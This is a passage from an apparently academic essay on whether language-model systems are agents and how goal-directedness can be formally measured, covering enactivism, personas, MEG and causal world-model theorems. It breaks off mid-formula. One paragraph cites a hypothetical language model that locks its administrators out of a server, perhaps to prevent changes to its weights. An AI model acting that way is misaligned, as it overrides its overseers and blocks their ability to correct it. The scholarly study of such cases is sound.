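Dung's account allows a system's goals to come from anywhere, including its designers. Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity by which living things sustain themselves, are stricter. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to be an individual in its own right, to be an active source of its interactions with the environment, and to regulate those interactions by norms. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps sustain itself.

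A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this definition. If it swims the wrong way it may starve, so in a sense it has failed by its own standard. Our negotiators look more like a thermostat, which fails only by its owner's standard when it lets a room freeze. If a negotiator pays twice what the van is worth, the buyer loses money, but the character, the session and the weights are unchanged. Bad outputs did change the weights during training, but the developers decided what counted as bad.

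In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use the term "interlocutor automata" in discussing language models. They also discuss what a person and a model do together, which they call "midtended" agency. Earlier technologies extended what people could do, while this coupling comes closer to producing their intentions. For example, someone who plans to buy a cheap van but decides to lease one after an hour's chat with a model may find it hard to say whose idea the lease was.

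One objection is that people pursue goals that don't sustain them. A hunger striker, for example, is an agent but refuses the food needed to stay alive. Some enactivists reply that habits and ways of life can sustain themselves too. This is plausible, but it makes it harder to deny that a character played by a language model is an agent, because the character's earlier lines lead the model to continue playing it.

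The definition also isn't restricted to living things. Suppose the buyer's negotiator keeps a share of each deal, pays for its own servers and shuts down when the money runs out. It would then help to sustain itself, but it would be odd if a change in who pays for the servers turned a non-agent into an agent while every email stayed the same. An enactivist can answer that something is now at stake for the negotiator. That may be relevant to whether things can go well or badly for it, but it doesn't help much to predict what it will say about the clutch.

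### Actions that are up to the agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, start from the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is an entity that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores, because people decided that. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that what is up to an agent depends on its environment, the range of things it can do, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and that its actions then change all three.

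Some accounts of agency require a threshold as well as degrees because we treat agents differently from other things. For example, people who know that their cat likes to push things off tables stop leaving mugs out. We also trust other people to understand why something is wrong, whereas we only rely on machines.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that current language models are not yet agents. In our example, the negotiators differ only in their instructions. If we swapped the instructions, the negotiators would swap sides, and their past experiences would not prevent it. The software picks words partly at random, so a negotiator might have made a different offer, but this randomness doesn't give the negotiator control over which offer it makes.

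This requirement may be the easiest of the four to meet by engineering. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil themselves suggest combining an architecture that lets simulated characters remember their experiences with modules that let a model use outside tools. If the buyer's negotiator kept notes, after fifty deals it might open with higher offers than a fresh copy would, because low ones had driven sellers away. That habit would come from its own history. Someone else would still have given it its basic aim, but breeders also gave sheepdogs the urge to herd, and we still think the dog chooses which sheep to go after first.

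### Weights, sessions and threads

The notes from those fifty deals would be in a file, and the weights would be unchanged, so it matters which of these we call an agent. The philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* discusses the question in terms of "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing that belief, whether or not it really has the belief. Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this largely sidesteps the interesting problems.

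Chalmers looks for something that does the processing in a conversation, lasts through it and has coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, go through the main candidates:

- **The model**, as defined by its weights, would have to want both a high and a low price for the same van. It also doesn't change during a conversation.
- **The hardware** fits no better. One chip can work on both negotiations at once, while successive emails from a single negotiator may come from New York, Texas and California.
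- **The session** is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. On this view there are two agents, one for each side.
- **The thread** is like the session, except that it survives a change of model partway through. Chalmers prefers this view.

*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* recounts an analogy from Chalmers that makes the idea of an agent spread over several machines less strange. An online shopping cart also runs on hardware around the world, and customers have no trouble treating it as one cart.

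The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. In his view there is no lasting partner, because too little connects the network's run for one token to its run for the next beyond the transcript and the similarity of the weights.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores intermediate results for each token and draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. They prefer sessions to threads for the same reason. A new model can't use the old model's stored results, so it has to reread the transcript and build its own. If the first model had been leading up to a final offer, the second might settle on another plan.

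However, when a conversation moves to another server, these results are usually rebuilt from the transcript, even if the model stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin think the session can survive this because the rebuilt results are almost identical. If so, the transcript and the weights together are enough to restore everything that matters. Birch's opponents then get the continuity they argue for, but it depends heavily on the transcript.

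### Characters and the model that plays them

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that the character "believes" or "wants" something, as we do with characters in a novel, without concluding that the system has a human-like mind. They made no strong claim about whether the system really lacks mental states. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* considers a stronger version in which it does lack them, so neither negotiator wants anything.

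But role play normally involves a player. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor intends it to, and we can predict fictional characters because their authors worked out how they would behave. If nothing in the model has beliefs or intentions, something else has to explain why the predictions succeed. One could compare the model to a party game in which each player adds a few words to a story after seeing only the last fragment, producing a readable story without an author. This comparison fits base models, which drift between voices, but it fits our negotiators much less well, since each one keeps to its aim and takes account of new offers.

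Frankish describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires. In a test, ChatGPT answered a series of questions about the novelist Balzac in ways that we could predict by assuming it believed that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It even recommended the town to an imaginary fan who wanted to visit the place where he married. By this standard, models have millions of beliefs. But Dennett's method derives desires from a system's needs, and a language model has none. Frankish therefore attributes to the models only a desire to play the "chat game", which means producing replies that are cooperative by human standards.

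On this view, both of our negotiators have the same basic desire, to play the chat game, and their instructions give them different rules. But we can't predict the next offer from that desire alone. We also need to suppose that one negotiator wants a low price, if only as a means of playing well. Frankish also explains that we attribute more desires to people because their words are connected to a much wider range of non-linguistic behaviour. A chatbot in 2024 had little such behaviour, but a system that books an inspection, transfers money and arranges delivery has more, so by Frankish's own reasoning it is a better candidate for having desires about vans.

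Others treat the characters that models produce as candidates. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that these characters have minds, and that a character can continue even if several models take turns producing it. Beckmann and Butlin consider only *personas*, stable characters with a broad set of values and dispositions that recur in different conversations. The clearest case is the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. Many roles are shallower. In one study they cite, a model refused harmful requests when it played Voldemort as an assistant would, while a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not.

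The two negotiators may be shallow roles of this kind. If someone asked each of them to forge an inspection report and both refused, their behaviour would be easier to predict from the assistant's values than from their opposed aims. Beckmann and Butlin describe one view on which all the activity of a given persona in a given model belongs to a single mind, so the same mind would be negotiating both sides of the van deal.

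They also ran a small experiment on what sustains a persona. They gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model, a conversation in which the model had come to claim that it was conscious. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier words towards the assistant persona, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" every time. This is preliminary evidence, from one model, that a persona is more than a reader's impression of the text, but it doesn't show that the persona is a separate agent. A new persona that takes over mid-conversation has access to everything the old one stored, which looks more like one individual changing character than one individual replacing another.

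### The model with its software

A remaining option is to count the whole package, including the instructions, memory and tools, as the agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that even this package struggles to meet any standard of agency because its identity is too unstable. They think an agent must first satisfy four conditions. It must be distinguishable from its environment and from other agents, remain the same agent during a run, and remain the same agent from one run to the next. Its actions and the description we use to identify it must also be consistent.

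They trace the trouble to four features of language models. The model keeps no record between calls, its output is partly random, small changes of wording can have large effects, and it perceives and acts only through text. Adding a memory doesn't solve this, because the model receives the memory as more text. The buyer's negotiator might have a note that it will never pay more than £8,000 and still offer £8,500 in its next email. Memory also blurs the boundaries between agents, since it is unclear whether two negotiators that share a file of notes are two agents or one.

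Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies vary too. They reply that a person persists however we describe them, and a company persists through stable legal practices. But the company example seems to support the objection. If record-keeping and law can give a company an identity, an operator could do much the same for a negotiator by giving it a fixed account, its own memory and a log of its actions. The contradictory offers are a more serious problem, because record-keeping doesn't prevent them. We can measure how often they happen, and Perrier and Bennett accept that the extent of the damage is largely an empirical question. They propose testing, both before and after deployment, how well an agent keeps its identity.

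*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, counts agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The van deal has two agents by this method. Ten sessions that all bargained for the buyer and shared their notes might count as one agent.

The choice of candidate also affects whether Ward's two criteria are equivalent. The model's weights can handle a wide range of environments, from haggling to programming, but have no single coherent goal. The buyer's negotiator does have one, but we have seen it in only one environment. If we combine the model's range with the negotiator's goal, we may think we have found a system that meets the adaptation criterion when neither does. To avoid this mistake, an experimenter can keep the model, instructions and software fixed, put that combination into many environments, and test whether it still tries to get the van cheaply.

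## Formal definitions of agents and goal-directedness

To test whether a system still tries to buy the van cheaply in a new environment, an experimenter needs a way to score its behaviour. Three groups, each including researchers from the AI company DeepMind, have proposed formulas or procedures that could do this. Two measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, which makes Ward's description criterion precise. The third tests whether a system changes its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change, which is closer to the adaptation criterion.

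### A goal or a fixed rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of explanations into a calculation. An observer considers two explanations of the same behaviour. Either the system is a *device*, which responds to its inputs by some rule, or it is an *agent*, which picks the outputs that best serve some goal. The observer lists possible devices $d$ and possible utility functions $u$, gives each a weight $w$, and works out how probable the observed actions $a$ were, given the inputs $x$, under each list:

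$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\,P(a \mid x, d), \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u\,P(a \mid x, u).$$

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, a) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. They average over all values of $\varepsilon$.

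Suppose an object on a grid takes ten steps to the right through empty squares. One balloon lies ahead of it in the same row, and three others lie elsewhere. The observer considers four goals, one for each balloon. If the object wants the balloon ahead, every step was the best one available, so the ten steps have probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{10}$, which averages to 1/11. This goal has a quarter of the weight and the other three add almost nothing, so $M_g$ is about 1/44. If the object is a device, the observer assumes it responds to an empty square with fixed but unknown probabilities for its four possible moves. Averaged over all such probabilities, the ten steps have probability 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore about 87%.

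If the observer had considered forty balloons, with only one straight ahead, $M_g$ would be about 1/440 and the probability would fall to 39%, although the object did the same thing. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call the probability subjective and say it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

They tried the method on a grid with walls and four balloons. The devices responded only to the square ahead and their own last move, which still allowed about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table lists a score for each explanation, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under that explanation. Lower scores are better, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring explanation by about 2.7.

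| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours an agent by odds of over 900 to 1, and the inefficient path favours one even more strongly, because the longer path was hard to explain in any other way. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the path of the object following the walls much better than a desire to avoid them does. The object that changes balloons looks like an agent only if the observer allows for agents that change their minds. Otherwise, the agent explanation scores 92.1, where lower is better, and the device explanation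 scores better.

The random path shows a weakness of the method. Guessing each move at random would give a loss of about 138.6, so neither explanation is any good. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the object is a device, because it assumes that one of the two explanations is right.

For systems outside such a small world, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that describes it. However, one can also write any agent as a device by putting a planner and a goal into a single program. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of the planner, which limits how strong the evidence for an agent can get. They therefore consider also penalizing devices for computing time. But this would penalize devices for planning without penalizing agents for it, and almost everything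 might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

These choices matter less for a system like the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its mechanical description is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A language model's weights are just as unwieldy, so the method would favour describing the model as having a goal wherever a short goal predicts what it does.

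Some penalty on complicated goals is necessary. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that for any system with deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and supposed environment makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The proof works by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. We therefore learn nothing from the fact that a system behaves optimally for some goal, and an observer has to say which goals are too contrived to count. McGregor and colleagues don't offer a rule for this, but suspect that limits on memory and computation will be part of the answer.

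One could also look inside the system instead of comparing predictions. Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), propose checking whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about things it can't observe, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This would partly satisfy a representationalist, but it requires a full description of how the system works.

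### Adapting when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the comparison of agents with devices considers only what a system actually does. It defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so an observer who looks only at the result might take it for an agent with that goal. But if the pipe were wider, a plumber trying to block it would fetch a bigger rock, while the rock itself would stay the same size, so the rock is not an agent under this definition.

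Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

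If the mouse goes left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If someone changes $q$ to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. They also swap if $p$ falls to 0.25, because the best way to reach the right-hand square is then to aim left and slip. If both numbers change, going right is best again. A mouse that simply runs towards the likeliest place for cheese would respond correctly to the change in $q$ but not to the change in $p$.

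To describe these changes, Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* record what happens on one occasion, here the mouse's choice ($D$), its final position ($X$) and whether it gets the cheese ($U$). Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, for the rule that produces it. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde{X}$ is fixed by $p$, and $\tilde{U}$ is fixed by $q$. If we move the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, we change only an object-level variable and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Moving it for every later trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change.

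Their procedure for finding agents works roughly as follows:

1. Choose two variables, $W$ and $V$, and hold all the others fixed. Change $W$ and see whether $V$ responds. If it ever does, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. Take each arrow that runs from one mechanism $\tilde{W}$ to another mechanism $\tilde{V}$. Make everything that $W$ directly affects ignore it. If $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not just as a means to something else.
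3. Now make everything that $V$ directly affects ignore $V$. If $\tilde{V}$ stops responding, its earlier response was for the sake of $V$'s consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both tests, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility, meaning something that an agent is trying to influence. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to one agent.

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so there are arrows from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The arrow from the cheese passes both tests. $U$ has no effects to cut in step 2, and in step 3 the mouse's choices no longer affect its position, so it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from the ice fails in step 2, because once the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the floor is. The procedure therefore identifies one agent, the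 mouse, whose goal is cheese and for whom position is only a means of getting it.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. The most demanding of these are that agents always respond optimally to changes they know about and that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. Kenton and colleagues also showed that the procedure wrongly counts a person and a helpful robot as a single agent if the two share one utility. It could easily do the same for a language model and its user. It would also count our two van negotiators as one agent if the experimenter recorded only the final price, since both adapt to whatever determines the price. Recording each side's gain as a separate variable would distinguish them.

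The results therefore depend on which variables the experimenter includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In an online discussion, Kenton suggested merging variables when there are too many to test. Kenton expected that how coarsely they are merged would not affect whether there is any agency at all, but had no results to show this. Some merging would be necessary in practice, because step 1 requires testing every combination of values of the other variables.

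By this definition, people are agents, and we can easily test this by telling them about a change. A thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they consider reinforcement learning training an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally is not one, because it no longer learns. On their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

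### Fixed weights and changing prompts

This verdict may not apply to a language model, even though its weights normally stay fixed after training, because its prompt can describe a change. Suppose we describe the mouse's situation to a model, with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, and ask it to choose a direction that will get the cheese. Then we ask again with $q = 0.1$, with $p = 0.25$, and with both changes. If its answers are right, left, left and right, in that order, it has adapted as a cheese-seeking mouse would. We could also run the cutting tests, for example by telling the model that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and checking whether the model's choice still depends on the ice.

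Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what we count as the policy. If it is the rule that maps everything the model reads to everything it writes, the policy was the same all four times and only the input changed. If we treat the facts about ice and cheese as background and define the policy as how the model plays given those facts, then it did change. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that any judgement about whether a system adapts depends on an earlier choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

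MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the definition in *Discovering Agents* for a closely related reason. The definition does not specify which variables are mechanisms, and that choice can change whether the procedure finds an agent. In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it. The procedure finds no agent if we treat the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable, but it finds one if we call the position a mechanism, even though the causal relationships are essentially the same.

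I think the broad reading of "policy", which covers everything the model reads, proves too much.

 

A person's behaviour also follows from their history and how their brain works, yet we still say that people adapt. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can use words to tell them about changes, and we can do the same with a language model. So the definition seems to allow a model with fixed weights to be an agent with respect to changes it can learn about from its context.

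This is a low bar, however, because a thermostat with a switch labelled "cooler attached", which reverses its rule, also adapts when someone flips the switch. A capable language model may cope with many kinds of change, including some that nobody prepared it for. Ward's criterion covers this range with the word "robustly", while the definition in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes or no for whichever changes the experimenter tries. How the system finds out about a change also matters. A model that reverses its moves when the prompt describes reversed controls might not do so when the only evidence is that its first few moves go the wrong way.

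### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues also use prediction, but propose a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. MEG covers only part of what Dung means by agency, but *Agency from a causal perspective*, by several of the same researchers, interprets agency as goal-directedness, meaning that a system acts as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

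To make predictions from a goal, we have to say how an imperfect agent would pursue it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves that level, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal itself (entropy is a measure of randomness). For a single choice, this gives

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a'])}.$$

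The number $\beta$ says how reliably the system pursues $u$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more often. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|A|}\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. For a task with several decisions, we add up the terms, and the prediction for each decision takes later ones into account.

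Suppose the cheese is on the right, the floor isn't slippery, and a mouse goes right 90% of the time. Let $u$ be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

1. The best prediction has $\beta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which gives going right a probability of $3/(3 + \tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.9$.
2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is $0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$.
3. Guessing at random gives $\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$.
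4. The score is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

A mouse that flips a coin scores 0, and one that always goes right scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural units, or about 0.28 bits. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so 5 bits is the highest possible score in a task with five two-way choices but a low score in a task with a hundred.

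A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They argue that the score measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and a mouse is also unlikely to miss the cheese that often by chance. They add that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than random, but they keep the simpler version. That is reasonable for deciding whether a system has goals at all, but telling whether it is helping its user or working against them also requires the sign.

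The researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid world of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes pushes the system towards a cliff on its way to a goal. They calculated the best possible policy for goals of different sizes. When the goal was a single square, the policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was meant to pursue. When the goal covered four squares, the score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. They then searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, and for the four-square goal they found one that scored 35.4 on average. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its behaviour much better than the full four-square goal did.

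In another experiment, policies took random actions some of the time. When 10% of their actions were random, the official reward scored 2.4, while the best utility function the search found scored 26.1. The likely reason is that, under this measure, a competent system should make fewer mistakes where the consequences are worse, but these policies made them as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. So a low score for a particular goal can mean that the system errs in an unexpected way, not that it has no goal.

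MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, because we can suppose that its goal is to do exactly what it does. Calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us very little. For the buyer's negotiator, we should instead use a variable such as the price of the van. Even then, we have to run other policies in the same environment to calculate the score, so a set of saved emails isn't enough.

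They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. This helps experimenters who don't have time to see how a long plan turns out, but it also means that a high score for a near-term goal doesn't show that the system pursues that goal for its own sake.

MEG and the definition in *Discovering Agents* disagree about some systems. A trained policy that always takes the shortest route to the cheese can get the maximum MEG score, but it fails the adaptation test if it can't respond to any change in the ice. Even the rock scores 3 bits if we treat its size as a choice among eight sizes and only its actual size blocks the pipe. Conversely, a mouse that goes right 51% of the time when the cheese is on the right, and 49% of the time when it is on the left, does adapt a little,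 but its MEG score is less than a thousandth of a bit.

These cases count against Ward's claim that the two criteria are essentially equivalent, at least if the description only has to work in the environment where we observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work calculate MEG in deliberately altered environments. The rock and the inflexible policy would then lose much of their advantage, because their supposed goals would no longer predict what they do. The two criteria become closer as the description has to be useful in a wider range of environments.

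### Coarse and fine goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their most important argument is about how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. We can add another condition to any description of a goal, and what the system has done so far may fit the description with or without it.

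In CliffWorld, for example, a four-square goal and a narrower one both fit an optimal policy. The search selected the narrow goal because it scored goals only on predictive success. An observer who penalised complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues do, might choose the broad one if it had a shorter description. Some penalty is necessary because a finer description can usually be made to fit at least as well as a coarse one, but no theorem determines how large the penalty should be.

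Defenders can answer that experiments can address many of these questions. We can replace the cheese with nuts, or feed the mouse first. In CliffWorld, we could block the nearest goal square, let the system learn about the change, and see whether it heads for another. If two descriptions of a goal give the same predictions in every environment where anyone will use the system, it makes no practical difference which is right.

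This answer is less reassuring when nobody can safely test the environment that matters. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that blocks its administrators' access to a server. Its goal might be to keep everyone out, or only to prevent changes to its weights. If every test involves someone trying to change the weights, both goals predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour only when an administrator logs in for some other reason.

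Some of their other objections are weaker. In one, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, so acting at random is indistinguishable from trying to reach the black hole. They say the measure may or may not count this mouse as goal-directed, depending on how we formalise the case. But if every action has the same utility, the most random policy is the only one in the comparison, and the score is 0 for any behaviour. That seems right, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence of a goal, and the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence either way.

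Their example of two mice is harder to handle. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, we can't calculate how a mouse with a given goal would act without a theory of how the two reason about each other, and the calculations quickly become too large. With two negotiators, we could hold one's policy fixed and score the other against it, but the result would apply only to that opponent.

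Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment shows that identifying a task from raw weights can be hard. But sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the relevant sense, and most probes use a network's activations rather than its weights.

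They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to describe it. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its adaptation all depend on a frame that the observer chooses. Defenders of such measures can accept most of this, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame still get the same answer when they measure it. Others can likewise check the claim that "the negotiator scores 3 bits for the price of the van in these fifty negotiations", whereas "the negotiator is goal-directed" doesn't specify which goal was measured or in which negotiations.

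Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to put agents into realistic simulations and observe their behaviour without first attributing goals to them. This avoids some doubtful assumptions about what goals are. But predicting behaviour elsewhere from a simulation still requires deciding which patterns will carry over, and a goal that has persisted across many changes of environment is one of the better candidates.

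## Theorems on adaptation, world models and prediction

Ward infers that a system that adapts robustly has a causal model of the world, relying on a theorem that Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Later theorems cover systems that can achieve many goals, and how well we can predict a system's choices in a new environment from its choices in old ones. The theorems support Ward's inference under strong assumptions, but they don't make the two criteria equivalent.

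### Adapting to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt consider a system that makes a single decision that doesn't affect the rest of the environment. Diagnosis is an example, because calling an illness flu doesn't change the illness. They describe the environment with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The system might not observe all of these variables.

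An experimenter then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value, or by choosing at random between several such changes. The system learns what the change is but can't practise in the new environment. Its *regret* is the amount by which its policy $\pi$ falls short, on average, of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

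Richens and Everitt proved that if the system has zero regret after every change of this kind, to any variable in the environment, its policies determine the whole causal network behind its utility, including variables it never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate network, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem has exceptions for finely balanced environments, and it doesn't apply if one decision is always best, since a system could succeed without knowing anything. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

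The proof works by finding the points where the system's best decision changes. Suppose a mouse must go left or right without seeing the cheese, and a cook's presence affects which side the cheese is on. We know the mouse wants cheese, and we want to infer the rest of the setup from its choices.

1. Keep the cook out of the kitchen. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the cheese is then on the right.
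2. Tell the mouse that with probability $q$ we will leave the cheese alone, and that otherwise we will move it to the left. The cheese is now on the right with probability $qp$, so the mouse should go right only if $qp > \tfrac{1}{2}$.
3. Raise $q$ from 0 to 1. If the mouse switches from left to right at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.
4. Repeat with the cook kept in. If the mouse now switches at 0.83, the cheese is on the right 60% of the time, so the cook makes a difference.
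5. Repeat without interfering with the cook. A switch at 0.71 means that the cheese is on the right 70% of the time overall, so the cook must be in half the time.

The mouse only ever went left or right, yet its choices gave us a complete causal model of the kitchen.

Richens and Everitt's more realistic example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

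The theorem applies only to systems that succeed after a very large set of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that a system that copes with fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal network. That seems likely, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Achieving many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The system always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other.

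A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The system is competent to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

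Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any such system determines a world model, and gave a procedure for recovering it. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time, but we don't know that number. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press button A and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or press button B and then have it open more than $k$ times. We can infer from its first move which outcome it treats as more likely.

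| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

An optimal robot switches from B to A at $k = 7$, so we estimate that the door opens 7 times in 10. The robot would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and we need more attempts to narrow that range.

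A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 would have to switch at the same point. If it pressed A at $k = 6$, its chance of success would be at most 35%, and it needs at least 52% (0.8 times 65%). A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, if $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is our estimate of it, the error satisfies

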